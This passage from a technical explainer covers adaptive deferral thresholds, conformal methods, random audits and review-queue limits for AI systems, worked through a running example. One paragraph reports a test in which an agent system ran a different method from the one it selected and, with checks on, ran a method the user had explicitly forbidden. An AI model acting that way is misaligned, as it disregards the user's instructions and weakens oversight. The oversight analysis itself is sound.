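Gibbs and Candès tested their method on forecasts of how much stock prices would vary from day to day, given as ranges that should include the true value 90% of the time. Measured over two-year periods, the share of adaptive ranges that included the true value differed from 90% by no more than chance would explain. With a fixed α, the share differed from 90% by much more, for example for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The main results cover four stocks on which the fixed method had clearly failed, but the adaptive method did well on all 12 stocks that Gibbs and Candès examined.

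### What a long-run average can hide

A system can meet its long-run target and still make many errors in a row. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) forecast Amazon's share price with ranges meant to include it 90% of the time. With one of their forecasting models, the ranges included the price 90.2% of the time, but the longest run of misses averaged almost 29 forecasts. If misses were independent, any given five forecasts in a row would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of all missing.

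As with conformal abstention, deferred cases count as harmless, so the average error can be low even when the error rate among the answers is high. In the running example's first week, the model made 30 mistakes on the cases it kept, or 3% of all 1,000 cases. Suppose the operator sets a 3% target, and the model then gets worse while its scores stay the same, so it is right on only 80% of the cases scored 0.95. With a step size of 0.005 and a starting threshold of 0.85, the threshold passes 0.95 after about 220 cases and 27 mistakes. The system then defers everything until the threshold falls back to 0.95, answers a few cases, makes a mistake and starts deferring again.

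In the long run, the system makes 30 mistakes per 1,000 cases, as intended. One in five of its answers is still wrong, so it meets this target by answering only about 150 cases and deferring 850. The weekly cost is 1,150 units, which is less than the 1,600 under the fixed and percentile rules, which did not react, but more than the 1,000 it would cost to defer every case.

The operator could instead aim for a 5% error rate among answered cases by updating the threshold only after those cases. The threshold would again rise past 0.95, but it would stay there, because a system that answers nothing produces no updates. Deferring everything is correct while the model is this poor, but the system would keep doing so after someone repaired the model.

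A single threshold for all cases can also leave the mistakes concentrated in one group. If 100 of the 1,000 weekly cases are in Spanish, all 30 permitted mistakes could fall among them without changing the overall average. As with certified thresholds, setting a separate threshold for each group protects each group but needs more data. A group with a tenth of the cases takes ten times as long to reach the same precision.

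### Why the system has to check the cases it keeps

The threshold update depends on whether the system was right in the cases it answered itself, but normally nobody reviews those cases. Reviewers see the deferred cases, which count as zero in the update whatever the reviewers find.

Counting unchecked answers as correct makes the threshold useless. With a target error rate of 10% and a step size of 0.1, each unchecked answer lowers the threshold by 0.01. After 35 unchecked answers, the threshold has fallen from 0.95 to 0.60, and the system in the example answers every case, however many of its answers are wrong. Reviewing deferred cases can't replace the missing checks, because accuracy may fall only among high-scoring cases, which the system doesn't defer.

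Someone therefore has to check at least a sample of the answers that the system keeps. Zhao and colleagues adapted quantile tracking to partial feedback of this kind. If p_t is the probability of seeing the label for case t, their update is

q_{t+1} = q_t + (γ/p_t)(err_t − α) × obs_t,

where q is the cutoff, γ is the step size, and obs_t is 1 if the label arrives and 0 if it doesn't. When the probability is 20%, each correction counts five times as much, which on average makes up for the four labels in five that never arrive.

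Dividing by a case's chance of being checked matters when that chance differs between cases. If it is the same for every case, the division only makes the step larger. Suppose an operator checks every doubtful case but only 5% of the confident ones. Without the division, the doubtful cases would dominate the corrections, and the threshold would hardly respond to mistakes among the confident ones.

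The method requires the operator to know these probabilities. It also requires that, among otherwise similar cases, wrong answers be no more likely to be labeled than right ones. A random sample meets the second requirement, but customer complaints do not, because people complain mostly about wrong answers.

Zhao and colleagues state their long-run guarantee as though it held in every run, but they prove it only on average over which labels arrive, so a single run can do worse. In the extreme case, no labels arrive and the cutoff never moves.

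### A robot whose teacher changes strategy

Zhao and colleagues used this update in ConformalDAgger, a method for robots that learn from a person's demonstrations and can ask for help, as in *ThriftyDAgger*. ConformalDAgger puts a range around the robot's intended action and adjusts its width so that the range usually includes what the expert would do. The robot asks for help when the range grows wider than a fixed cutoff. The width serves as the uncertainty score, and changing it in response to mistakes has much the same effect as moving the cutoff.

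The expert also intervenes at random on 20% of the time steps, which provides labels even when the robot's confidence is too high to trigger a request for help.

In the main simulation, a robot arm had to carry a cup to the expert's preferred place, which changed partway through the test. The share of steps in which the expert intervened rose immediately from about 20% to about 60%. Under EnsembleDAgger, an earlier method that relies mainly on disagreement between several versions of the robot's policy, it stayed near 30%. The right action had changed but the robot's surroundings had not, a kind of change that monitors without labels cannot detect, so there was little to make the versions disagree.

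Right after the expert's preference changed, ConformalDAgger's ranges missed the expert's action on up to 40% of steps, and this later fell to 20%. For EnsembleDAgger, the figures were 100% and 40%. Each episode lasted at most 100 steps and the ranges were reset at the start of each one, so the long-run guarantee explains little of these results. When the expert's preference didn't change, the two methods triggered requests for help about equally often.

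Zhao and colleagues also tested ConformalDAgger on a real robot arm that wiped a marker line off a whiteboard. It requested more help when the expert switched from straight strokes to a zigzag than when the expert did not change. After retraining, it produced a more distinct zigzag than EnsembleDAgger and another earlier method did, although the researchers judged this by eye.

The operator still has to choose a good fixed limit on the range. In the simulation, the chosen limit was 0.06. With a limit of 0.18 or above, the robot sometimes failed to ask, and only the random interventions kept correcting it.

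### Asking for help at random

A system can supply its own random checks by sometimes asking for help it doesn't appear to need. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in an algorithm called Strategic Oversight for Support-seeking. The algorithm's target, α, limits missed help, which is the share of cases the agent handled alone among those in which help would have improved the answer. The system can find out whether help would have mattered only by asking for it and comparing the two answers.

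For each case, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent drafts an answer, and a score s estimates the chance that help would improve it.
2. If s is at or above a threshold λ, the agent asks for help. If s is below λ, the agent still asks with probability μ.
3. If the agent asked, the system compares its answers with and without help.
4. If help made the answer materially better, the system moves the threshold. Otherwise the threshold stays where it is.

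A high score means that help is likely to be useful, so a lower threshold makes the agent ask more often. When a request above the threshold proves useful, the threshold rises by ηα. When a random request below the threshold proves useful, the threshold falls by

η(1 − μ − α)/μ.

With μ = 0.1, α = 0.2 and η = 0.01, the rise is 0.002 and the fall is 0.07. One useful random request therefore cancels 35 useful requests above the threshold. Its weight is this large because it represents about ten similar cases, nine of which the agent handled alone.

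If the agent never asked at random, the threshold could only rise. Each useful request would make the agent a little less likely to ask again, and it would never learn when it had missed help, so it would eventually stop asking.

### What the guarantee costs

Let N be the number of cases in which help would have improved the answer. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of missed help is at most α plus

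(1 + 2η/μ)/(ηN) + √(8 ln(4/δ)/(μN)) + 4 ln(4/δ)/(3μN).

The proof makes no assumptions about the cases, the agent or the helper, and it holds however poor the score is. A poor score makes the agent ask for help more often, rather than fail more often to ask when it needs help.

The cost shows up in μ, which appears in the denominator of every term. The table gives the permitted excess over the target for δ = 0.1 and η = 0.05:

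| μ | Random requests per 1,000 cases below the threshold | Excess at N = 10,000 | Excess at N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 61 points | 18 points |
| 0.1 | 100 | 18 points | 5.5 points |
| 0.3 | 300 | 10 points | 3.2 points |

The square-root term is usually the largest, so halving the excess takes about four times as many random requests. In the running example's first week, a helper who is always right would improve 130 answers. At that rate, N takes about 77 weeks to reach 10,000, and even then the guarantee with μ = 0.1 allows the share of missed help to exceed the target by 18 percentage points. The guarantee is a worst-case limit, though, and in the experiments the share of missed help approached the target on every task.

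### Four tasks, and the model's own judgement

Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on four tasks that need different kinds of help:

| Task | What the agent starts with | What help adds |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | The main complaint and first symptoms | Further history, examination findings and laboratory results |
| Questions about data tables | The question | The results of database queries |
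| Plans for a household robot | The chore | Where objects are and what the resident wants |
| Difficult math problems | The problem | A stronger model's advice on a doubtful step |

They ran each task with Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. Each model drafted an answer and then decided for itself whether to ask for help, and the researchers recorded the share of useful help it missed. They then set the algorithm's target to that share and compared how often the model and the algorithm asked for help.

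The algorithm performed best with scores learned during operation, when the system used the outcomes of its requests to predict from the prompt whether help would be useful. With these scores, it asked less often than the model in all 12 combinations of model and task. Learning a correction to the model's stated confidence worked in 11 of the 12. Stated confidence alone was unreliable, and for Qwen on table questions it led to far more requests than the model made on its own. The main comparison uses the best of several learned scores for each combination, which somewhat favours the algorithm. Newer models may also be better at judging when to ask.

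The target in these tests was the share of useful help the model already missed, so the comparison measures efficiency and doesn't show that the remaining errors were acceptable. A target for missed help also doesn't limit the number of mistakes. In the running example, with a helper who is always right, a 20% target leaves 26 of the 130 potential mistakes. If the model gets worse and the potential mistakes rise to 280, the same target leaves 56, even though the agent asks for help more often.

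On the tasks with a single right answer, the algorithm also ignores harm from the helper. If help turns a right answer into a wrong one, the system records only that help was not useful.

### A test with the wrong sign

Kotte ran the same tests on adaptive thresholds as on the fixed ones described earlier. The results at first seem to show that the approach works under gradual change but not on transfers between datasets. On the 16 transfers, the adaptive threshold did no better than the fixed one, exceeding the 10% target 14 times. It did much better under gradual change. With the data split by original order, it missed the target in 1 of 25 configurations, compared with 15 for the fixed threshold. When the riskiest cases became more common, its violation rate stayed below 12%, while the fixed threshold's reached 56%.

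The printed update, however, moves the threshold in the wrong direction:

λ_t = λ_{t−1} + γ(α − eff_t).

Here eff_t is the error if the system answered and 0 if it deferred. The system answers when its score is at least λ, so a mistake lowers the threshold and makes the system answer more cases. The formula has the same form as Gibbs and Candès's, but in their method a lower α_t makes the prediction sets larger and more cautious. Kotte's appendix repeats both the sign and the rule for answering, so it does not resolve the problem.

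Some of the results look as if the update was reversed. Average deferrals on the transfers fell from 59% to 26% as the step size increased. In 8 of the 16 transfers, the system deferred 10% of cases or fewer while getting 43–73% of its answers wrong. If the threshold had risen after mistakes, the system would have deferred far more. Unless the code differs from the paper, these experiments don't test error tracking, so neither the failures nor the successes are good evidence about it.

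Kotte also proves that, for any update, no system that ever answers can guarantee that its error rate on answered cases will always stay below the target, whatever the data. The system must decide whether to answer before anyone knows whether the answer is right, and if its first answer is wrong, the rate at that point is 100%. Kotte attributes this limit to the lack of labels for deferred cases, but those labels would not remove it, because the system would still have to decide before the outcome is known.

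### Monitors that allow constant checking

A monitor can still give a reliable account of the errors so far. The margins used to certify a fixed threshold hold for a planned number of checks. An operator who checks after every case gets many more chances to see a good result by luck. An anytime-valid margin is wide enough to hold at every moment at once. Kotte's version adds this margin to the error rate on n past cases:

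√( (n/4 + ρ) × (2 ln(1/δ) + ln((n/4 + ρ)/ρ)) ) / n,

where ρ is a constant, set to 25 in the tests. In the running example, suppose the target is 10%, δ is 0.1, and the operator considers only one threshold, which keeps the cases scored 0.95. With a steady error rate of 5%, the threshold passes after about 770 labelled cases, compared with 600 for a single planned check. Constant checking thus costs the operator about 170 extra labels.

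Kotte's monitor calculates this bound for many thresholds and uses only those that pass. It needs a label for every case, including the deferred ones. On the 16 transfers it deferred every case, so it never exceeded the target. It was more useful on easier data. With a 10% target, it answered 65% of cases in a data-extraction task and made no mistakes. With a 40% target, it answered 97% of cases in a name-finding task, with a 26% error rate.

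Because the bound averages over the whole past, it can be slow to show a decline. Suppose the model in the running example keeps its 5% error rate for 50 weeks, and the rate on the same 600 weekly cases then jumps to 20%. The bound takes almost 20 more weeks to exceed 10%, and the model makes about 2,300 mistakes in that time. This delay occurs even though every label is correct, and a cumulative reference period hides a decline in the same way.

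A test that restarts every week reacts much sooner. Kotte describes a suitable one, which works like a series of bets that the error rate is above the target. The total starts at 1, and each labelled answer multiplies it by 1 + κ(err − α), where κ is the size of the bet, err is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a right answer, and α is the target error rate. With a 5% target and κ = 2, a mistake multiplies the total by 2.9 and a right answer by 0.9.

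If the error rate is at or below 5%, the total does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If the error rate is 20%, the total reaches 100 after roughly 40 labelled answers. The test needs labels only for a random sample of the cases that the system answered. Without the weekly restart, months of good results would shrink the total to almost nothing, and it would take a long time to climb back to 100 after accuracy declined.

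### Late and mistaken labels

Labels for some tasks, such as fraud detection, can take months to arrive. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) applies each correction when its label arrives, up to D rounds late. The long-run guarantee still holds, but the parts of it that depend on the step size become D times as large. By the same reasoning, a delay of D cases in the deferral update given earlier adds at most about D mistakes to the total, however long the system runs.

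Over a long enough period those extra mistakes hardly affect the average, but they can all come at once. In the running example, if labels take two weeks to arrive, the unnoticed decline causes 240 mistakes before the first correction. The labels for those mistakes then keep raising the threshold after it is already high enough, so the system defers too much for a while.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) deals with delay by running several copies of its algorithm in turn. If labels arrive within 100 cases, the first of 100 copies handles cases 1, 101, 201 and so on, and always gets the label for one case before handling its next. But each copy gets only a hundredth of the data. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) adds that a late label's usefulness depends on whether it still carries information about the current case. For example, a three-month-old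 fraud label may mislead if the criminals have since changed their methods.

Mistaken labels do more lasting damage, because the rule holds the recorded error rate at the target α, and the true rate can differ. If the people checking answers miss a share m of the mistakes, the true rate can settle as high as α/(1 − m). With a 3% target, if they miss half the mistakes, the true rate can be as high as 6%.

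False alarms have the opposite effect. If checkers wrongly reject 2% of the 570 right answers that the model keeps in the example's first week, those rejections count as about 11 of the 30 mistakes that a 3% target allows, so the system defers more cases.

A checker can also make the same mistakes as the model. Software that still applied an old medical guideline would approve the model's outdated diagnoses, so the threshold would not rise.

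## Combining a deferral budget with a fixed floor and audits

All this checking takes reviewers' time, which is limited. Suppose the team in the running example can review 450 cases a week. In an ordinary week, the fixed cutoff of 0.9 sends them 400. After the decline in which confidence and accuracy both fell, it sends them 1,000, which is 550 more than they can review. Deferring the 40% of cases with the lowest confidence always stays within that limit, but after the same decline it lets through 120 mistakes a week.

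Asking the team to work faster may not help. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review quality can fall when approval requests are too frequent or rushed.

### What queueing models recommend

The shortage of reviewers is most extreme in content moderation. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. Lykouris and Weng argue that fixed thresholds use reviewers badly when the numbers of posts and reviewers vary. At busy times the backlog grows, and at quiet times the system decides doubtful cases that someone could have reviewed. Their method sends a post to review if the expected harm of relying on the AI's decision is greater than the delay another review would cause, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting.

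Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive the best rule for a language model with a queue of experts who are always right. It is Chow's rule with w, the expected cost of the extra delay, added to the cost of a review, so the system should defer when

L(1 − q) > c + w.

In the running example, a delay penalty of 1.5 units lowers the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.75, so the model answers the 300 cases scored 0.80 until the queue shortens.

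The system can learn q, the model's chance of being right, only from reviews of the cases it defers. If a few lucky results made some confidence level look reliable, the system might answer every case at that level and never collect the labels that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately low estimate of q, which rises as reviews accumulate. In tests with Qwen models on math and medical questions, taking the queue into account didn't help when experts finished each case before the next arrived, but it mattered when they fell behind. The analysis assumes that accuracy at each confidence level never changes. If accuracy fell at a level where the system had stopped deferring, the system could miss the decline.

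In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) let the model's reliability vary. Their policy answers more cases as the backlog grows, and defers more when the model becomes unreliable if the added risk outweighs the added congestion. In a simulation of content moderation, this policy made severe errors at a rate of 2.5%, compared with 4.7% for a policy that reacted only to the queue, at nearly the same total cost. A fixed threshold had a rate of 41%, but it was a weak baseline because it barely used the reviewers. Under that threshold, an average of only 0.22 cases were waiting or under review, so the five simulated reviewers were busy less than 5% of the time. Wang and Rachev's policy also had an unrealistic advantage, because it always had correct information about whether the model was in its unreliable state.

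Their most useful result shows when no threshold can work. For each state of the model, the operator calculates how many reviews it takes to keep the error cost of the answered cases within a limit, then averages these numbers over time. If the average exceeds the team's capacity, either the backlog grows indefinitely or the error cost exceeds its limit. In the running example, if the decline affected one week in five, the average would be 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 520 reviews a week, above the 450 available. Wang and Rachev conclude that the operator must then add reviewers or refuse work.

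Cases can wait a long time for review even when the average number of deferrals is below capacity. One bad week leaves 550 unreviewed cases, and ordinary weeks have room for only 50 extra, so clearing the backlog takes 11 weeks.

### A rule in four steps

A backlog is a reason to change which cases people review first, but it doesn't make wrong answers less harmful. The following rule keeps these two matters separate. It uses the running example as an illustration and hasn't been tested.

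1. The system ranks each case against its own recent scores and sends the lowest 40% to review, starting with the lowest.
2. It also defers every case that scores below a fixed floor of 0.9, whatever its rank.
3. Reviewers check a random 27 of the answers the system keeps each week, to estimate their error rate.
4. If the floor or the audit calls for more reviews than the team can do, the system takes on fewer kinds of cases or stops answering. The floor stays where it is.

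The ranking needs a limit on how long any case can wait, because reviewing the lowest scores first could leave cases just below the floor waiting indefinitely. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) models a similar problem with software that moves suspected strokes from blocked arteries to the front of a radiology queue. In the model, this delayed patients with bleeding around the brain by less than about 15 minutes on average when the software performed well, but by about 50 minutes when it raised many false alarms.

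The ranking also protects against an update that pushes every score above the floor, because it still sends the lowest 400 cases to review.

Narrowing the range of questions the system accepts is often enough. Suppose that 300 of the cases that used to score 0.95 now score 0.80, and that all of them concern a newly launched product. Under the floor, 700 cases then need review. If the system stops accepting questions about that product, only 400 of the other 700 cases need review. When all kinds of cases get harder, as in the full decline, narrowing doesn't help and the system has to stop answering.

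As in the earlier example of holding a payment, stopping is worthwhile only if it causes a smaller loss than answering. After the full decline, even the model's best answers cause an average loss of 2 units each, so a refusal must cause less than that. The operator should work this out before a backlog creates pressure to accept more mistakes.

### The three changes compared

The table compares this rule with a fixed threshold and a self-relative one. It shows how many reviews each rule triggers and how many mistakes it misses each week, once the reference period contains only new scores.

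| Change | Fixed: defer below 0.9 | Self-relative: defer lowest 40% | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 reviews, 30 mistakes | 400 reviews, 30 mistakes | 427 reviews, about 29 mistakes |
| Scores fall by 0.15, accuracy stays the same | 1,000 reviews, no mistakes | 400 reviews, 30 mistakes | 1,000 reviews, no mistakes |
| Scores and accuracy both fall | 1,000 reviews, no mistakes | 400 reviews, 120 mistakes | 1,000 reviews, no mistakes |
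| Accuracy falls, scores stay the same | 400 reviews, 120 mistakes | 400 reviews, 120 mistakes | 427 reviews and about 115 mistakes until the audit raises an alarm, then 1,000 reviews and no mistakes |

When the model's scores fall but its accuracy doesn't, the combined rule defers far too much. The model is still right on 95% of its best cases, but the system answers none of them, and 550 cases a week get neither an answer nor a review. The self-relative rule handles this change best.

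The team can soon tell from its reviews whether the model has got worse or only its scores have changed. Even if the team starts with the lowest scores, it reaches 50 of the model's 600 best cases in the first week. About 2 or 3 of the model's answers to those 50 will be wrong if only the scores have changed, compared with about 10 if the model has got worse. If the model is no worse, the operator can lower the floor to 0.8 once there are enough labelled cases to support it.

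A fall in accuracy alone doesn't affect the floor or the ranking. Only the audit can detect it, because only the audit samples the answers that the system keeps. The audit has about an 82% chance of raising an alarm in the first week and a 97% chance by the end of the second.

In an ordinary week, the audit costs 27 units and catches 1.35 mistakes on average, which saves 13.5 units. The net cost is therefore 13.5 units, or about 2% of the weekly total of 700.

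### How many answers to audit

The size of the audit depends on how small a decline the operator wants to notice. Şenol's detection bound gives the number of answers, n, for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change:

n = ((1.64σ₀ + 0.84σ₁) / (p₁ − p₀))²,

where p₀ and p₁ are now error rates instead of accuracies, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the matching standard deviations. A rise from 5% to 10% gives σ₀ = 0.218 and σ₁ = 0.3, so n is about 150. A rise from 5% to 20% needs only about 22 answers.

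The formula assumes that the number of mistakes follows a bell curve, which is only roughly true when the expected number is small. At a 5% error rate, 22 answers contain about one mistake on average. The formula sets the alarm at three mistakes, but the exact chance of a false alarm is then almost 10%. The example therefore uses 27 answers and an alarm at four mistakes, which gives a 4% chance of a false alarm and an 82% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate to 20%.

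A smaller weekly audit takes longer to detect a modest decline in accuracy. At 27 answers a week, the team needs between five and six weeks to check 150. If the error rate has risen to 10%, the model makes about 30 extra mistakes a week, or roughly 165 over that period. Checking 150 answers every week would cut the delay to one week, but it would take 123 more reviews a week, and the team has time for only 23.

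A 4% chance of a false alarm on each weekly test leads to about two false alarms a year. The operator can reduce unnecessary stoppages by checking a second sample before stopping the system, but this means a longer delay when the decline is real.

Part of any audit should be random. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether people still understand the research AI systems produce for them. It allows auditors to pick risky-looking work but recommends choosing some at random so they can track trends. It also calculates that if 25% of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. That calculation suits an audit in which a single failure prompts closer scrutiny. In the running example, a sample of 27 answers contains at least one mistake in about three out of four ordinary weeks, so the alarm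 has to depend on the number of mistakes.

### Combinations already published

Several published methods combine some of these parts. The closest to the full rule is the method in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026). It sends every case below a moving threshold to review and spot-checks a small random share of the rest. It simplifies the method by Kiyani and colleagues described earlier and, like that method, limits the share of the model's errors that escape review.

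With a 5% spot-check rate and a step size of 0.01, the guarantee allows the expected share of missed errors to differ from the target by up to 120 divided by the expected number of errors, so it is weak when errors are rare. In the running example, with 130 errors a week, the allowed difference is about 9 percentage points after ten weeks. A second version limits unreviewed mistakes as a share of all cases, and its guarantee allows that share to exceed the limit by only 1.2 points after the same ten weeks.

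Gibbs and colleagues tested the main method on existing data for safety screening, interview annotation, and text and image labelling. The error mostly stayed close to the target but slightly exceeded it on a set of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into unsafe replies. In the interview test, a stronger language model stood in for the human reviewer. The theory assumes that reviewers are always right. The method also has no fixed floor or limit on the number of reviews, so a team using it would still need a plan for a decline that calls for more reviews than it can handle.

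Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues set the floor under their agents' adaptive thresholds based on how similar the system rates unrelated texts from the same field. The floor is 0.20 for the check that a proposed method suits the problem. This is a low standard, since it only prevents the check from accepting pairs that look no more related than random ones.

The test compared three runs with all the checks on and three with them off. Without the checks, the system ran a different method from the one it had selected in two of the three runs. With them, it always ran the selected method, but in all three runs that was the one method the user had explicitly told it not to use. The test didn't isolate the effect of the floor.

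The main version of the system by Saeed and colleagues applies the stricter of two certified thresholds to unfamiliar inputs, and to all inputs after a drift alarm, so a detected change can only make the system more cautious. In tests of two Qwen models on unfamiliar tasks, this switching didn't change how often the error exceeded a 10% target. Applying the stricter threshold to every input worked better, and such a permanent floor doesn't depend on detecting the change first.

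Other methods supply only one part of the rule. Muric and Minton manage the review budget with two thresholds on the probability that a case belongs to a category. The system accepts cases above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to people. If the goal is overall accuracy, a limited budget is best spent on the cases with probabilities closest to 0.5. Their printed objective counts only correct acceptances, so accepting everything without review would maximise it. Operators should use the alternative objective the paper mentions, which counts all correct decisions. Muric and Minton tested the policy only in simulations with perfectly calibrated scores. Both thresholds move to fit the budget, so neither is a fixed floor.

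The alarm in step 3 can use Heinrichs's method, which adds a margin for chance to the tolerance described earlier. The margin allows for repeated checks and for mistakes that come in runs, although its limit on false alarms becomes exact only as the amount of data grows. In tests on simulated and real data, the method detected relevant changes better than the comparison methods. It also raises an alarm when quality improves, which could help an operator notice that a 40% deferral rate has become wasteful.

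### Objections

A fixed floor goes out of date whenever the scale of the scores changes. For planned updates, the operator can keep a set of labelled cases, rescore them with the new model and adjust the floor before release. This doesn't help when the cases change or when an outside supplier alters the model without notice. The system may then stop unnecessarily until reviewers have checked enough cases.

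Audits are a heavier burden on small systems, because the number of answers that must be checked depends on the error rates and hardly at all on the volume of work. Checking 27 answers a week is trivial for a system that answers 60,000 cases, but it means reviewing almost half the work of a system that answers 60. Operators of a small system may have to accept that audits will take longer to detect a decline or will detect only large ones.

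Small samples also miss rare, severe errors. If one answer in 1,000 causes serious harm, an audit of 27 answers has less than a 3% chance of including one. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 3,000 answers, or more than two years of weekly audits. Since the audit covers only 27 of every 600 answers, about 22 severe errors would occur on average by the time it caught the first. To guard against such errors, the operator can require review of certain actions regardless of the system's confidence. *Agent-Native Applications* describes checkpoints where the software enforces human review of predefined actions. For example, an operator could require approval for every irreversible payment and subtract those reviews from the team's capacity before allocating the rest.
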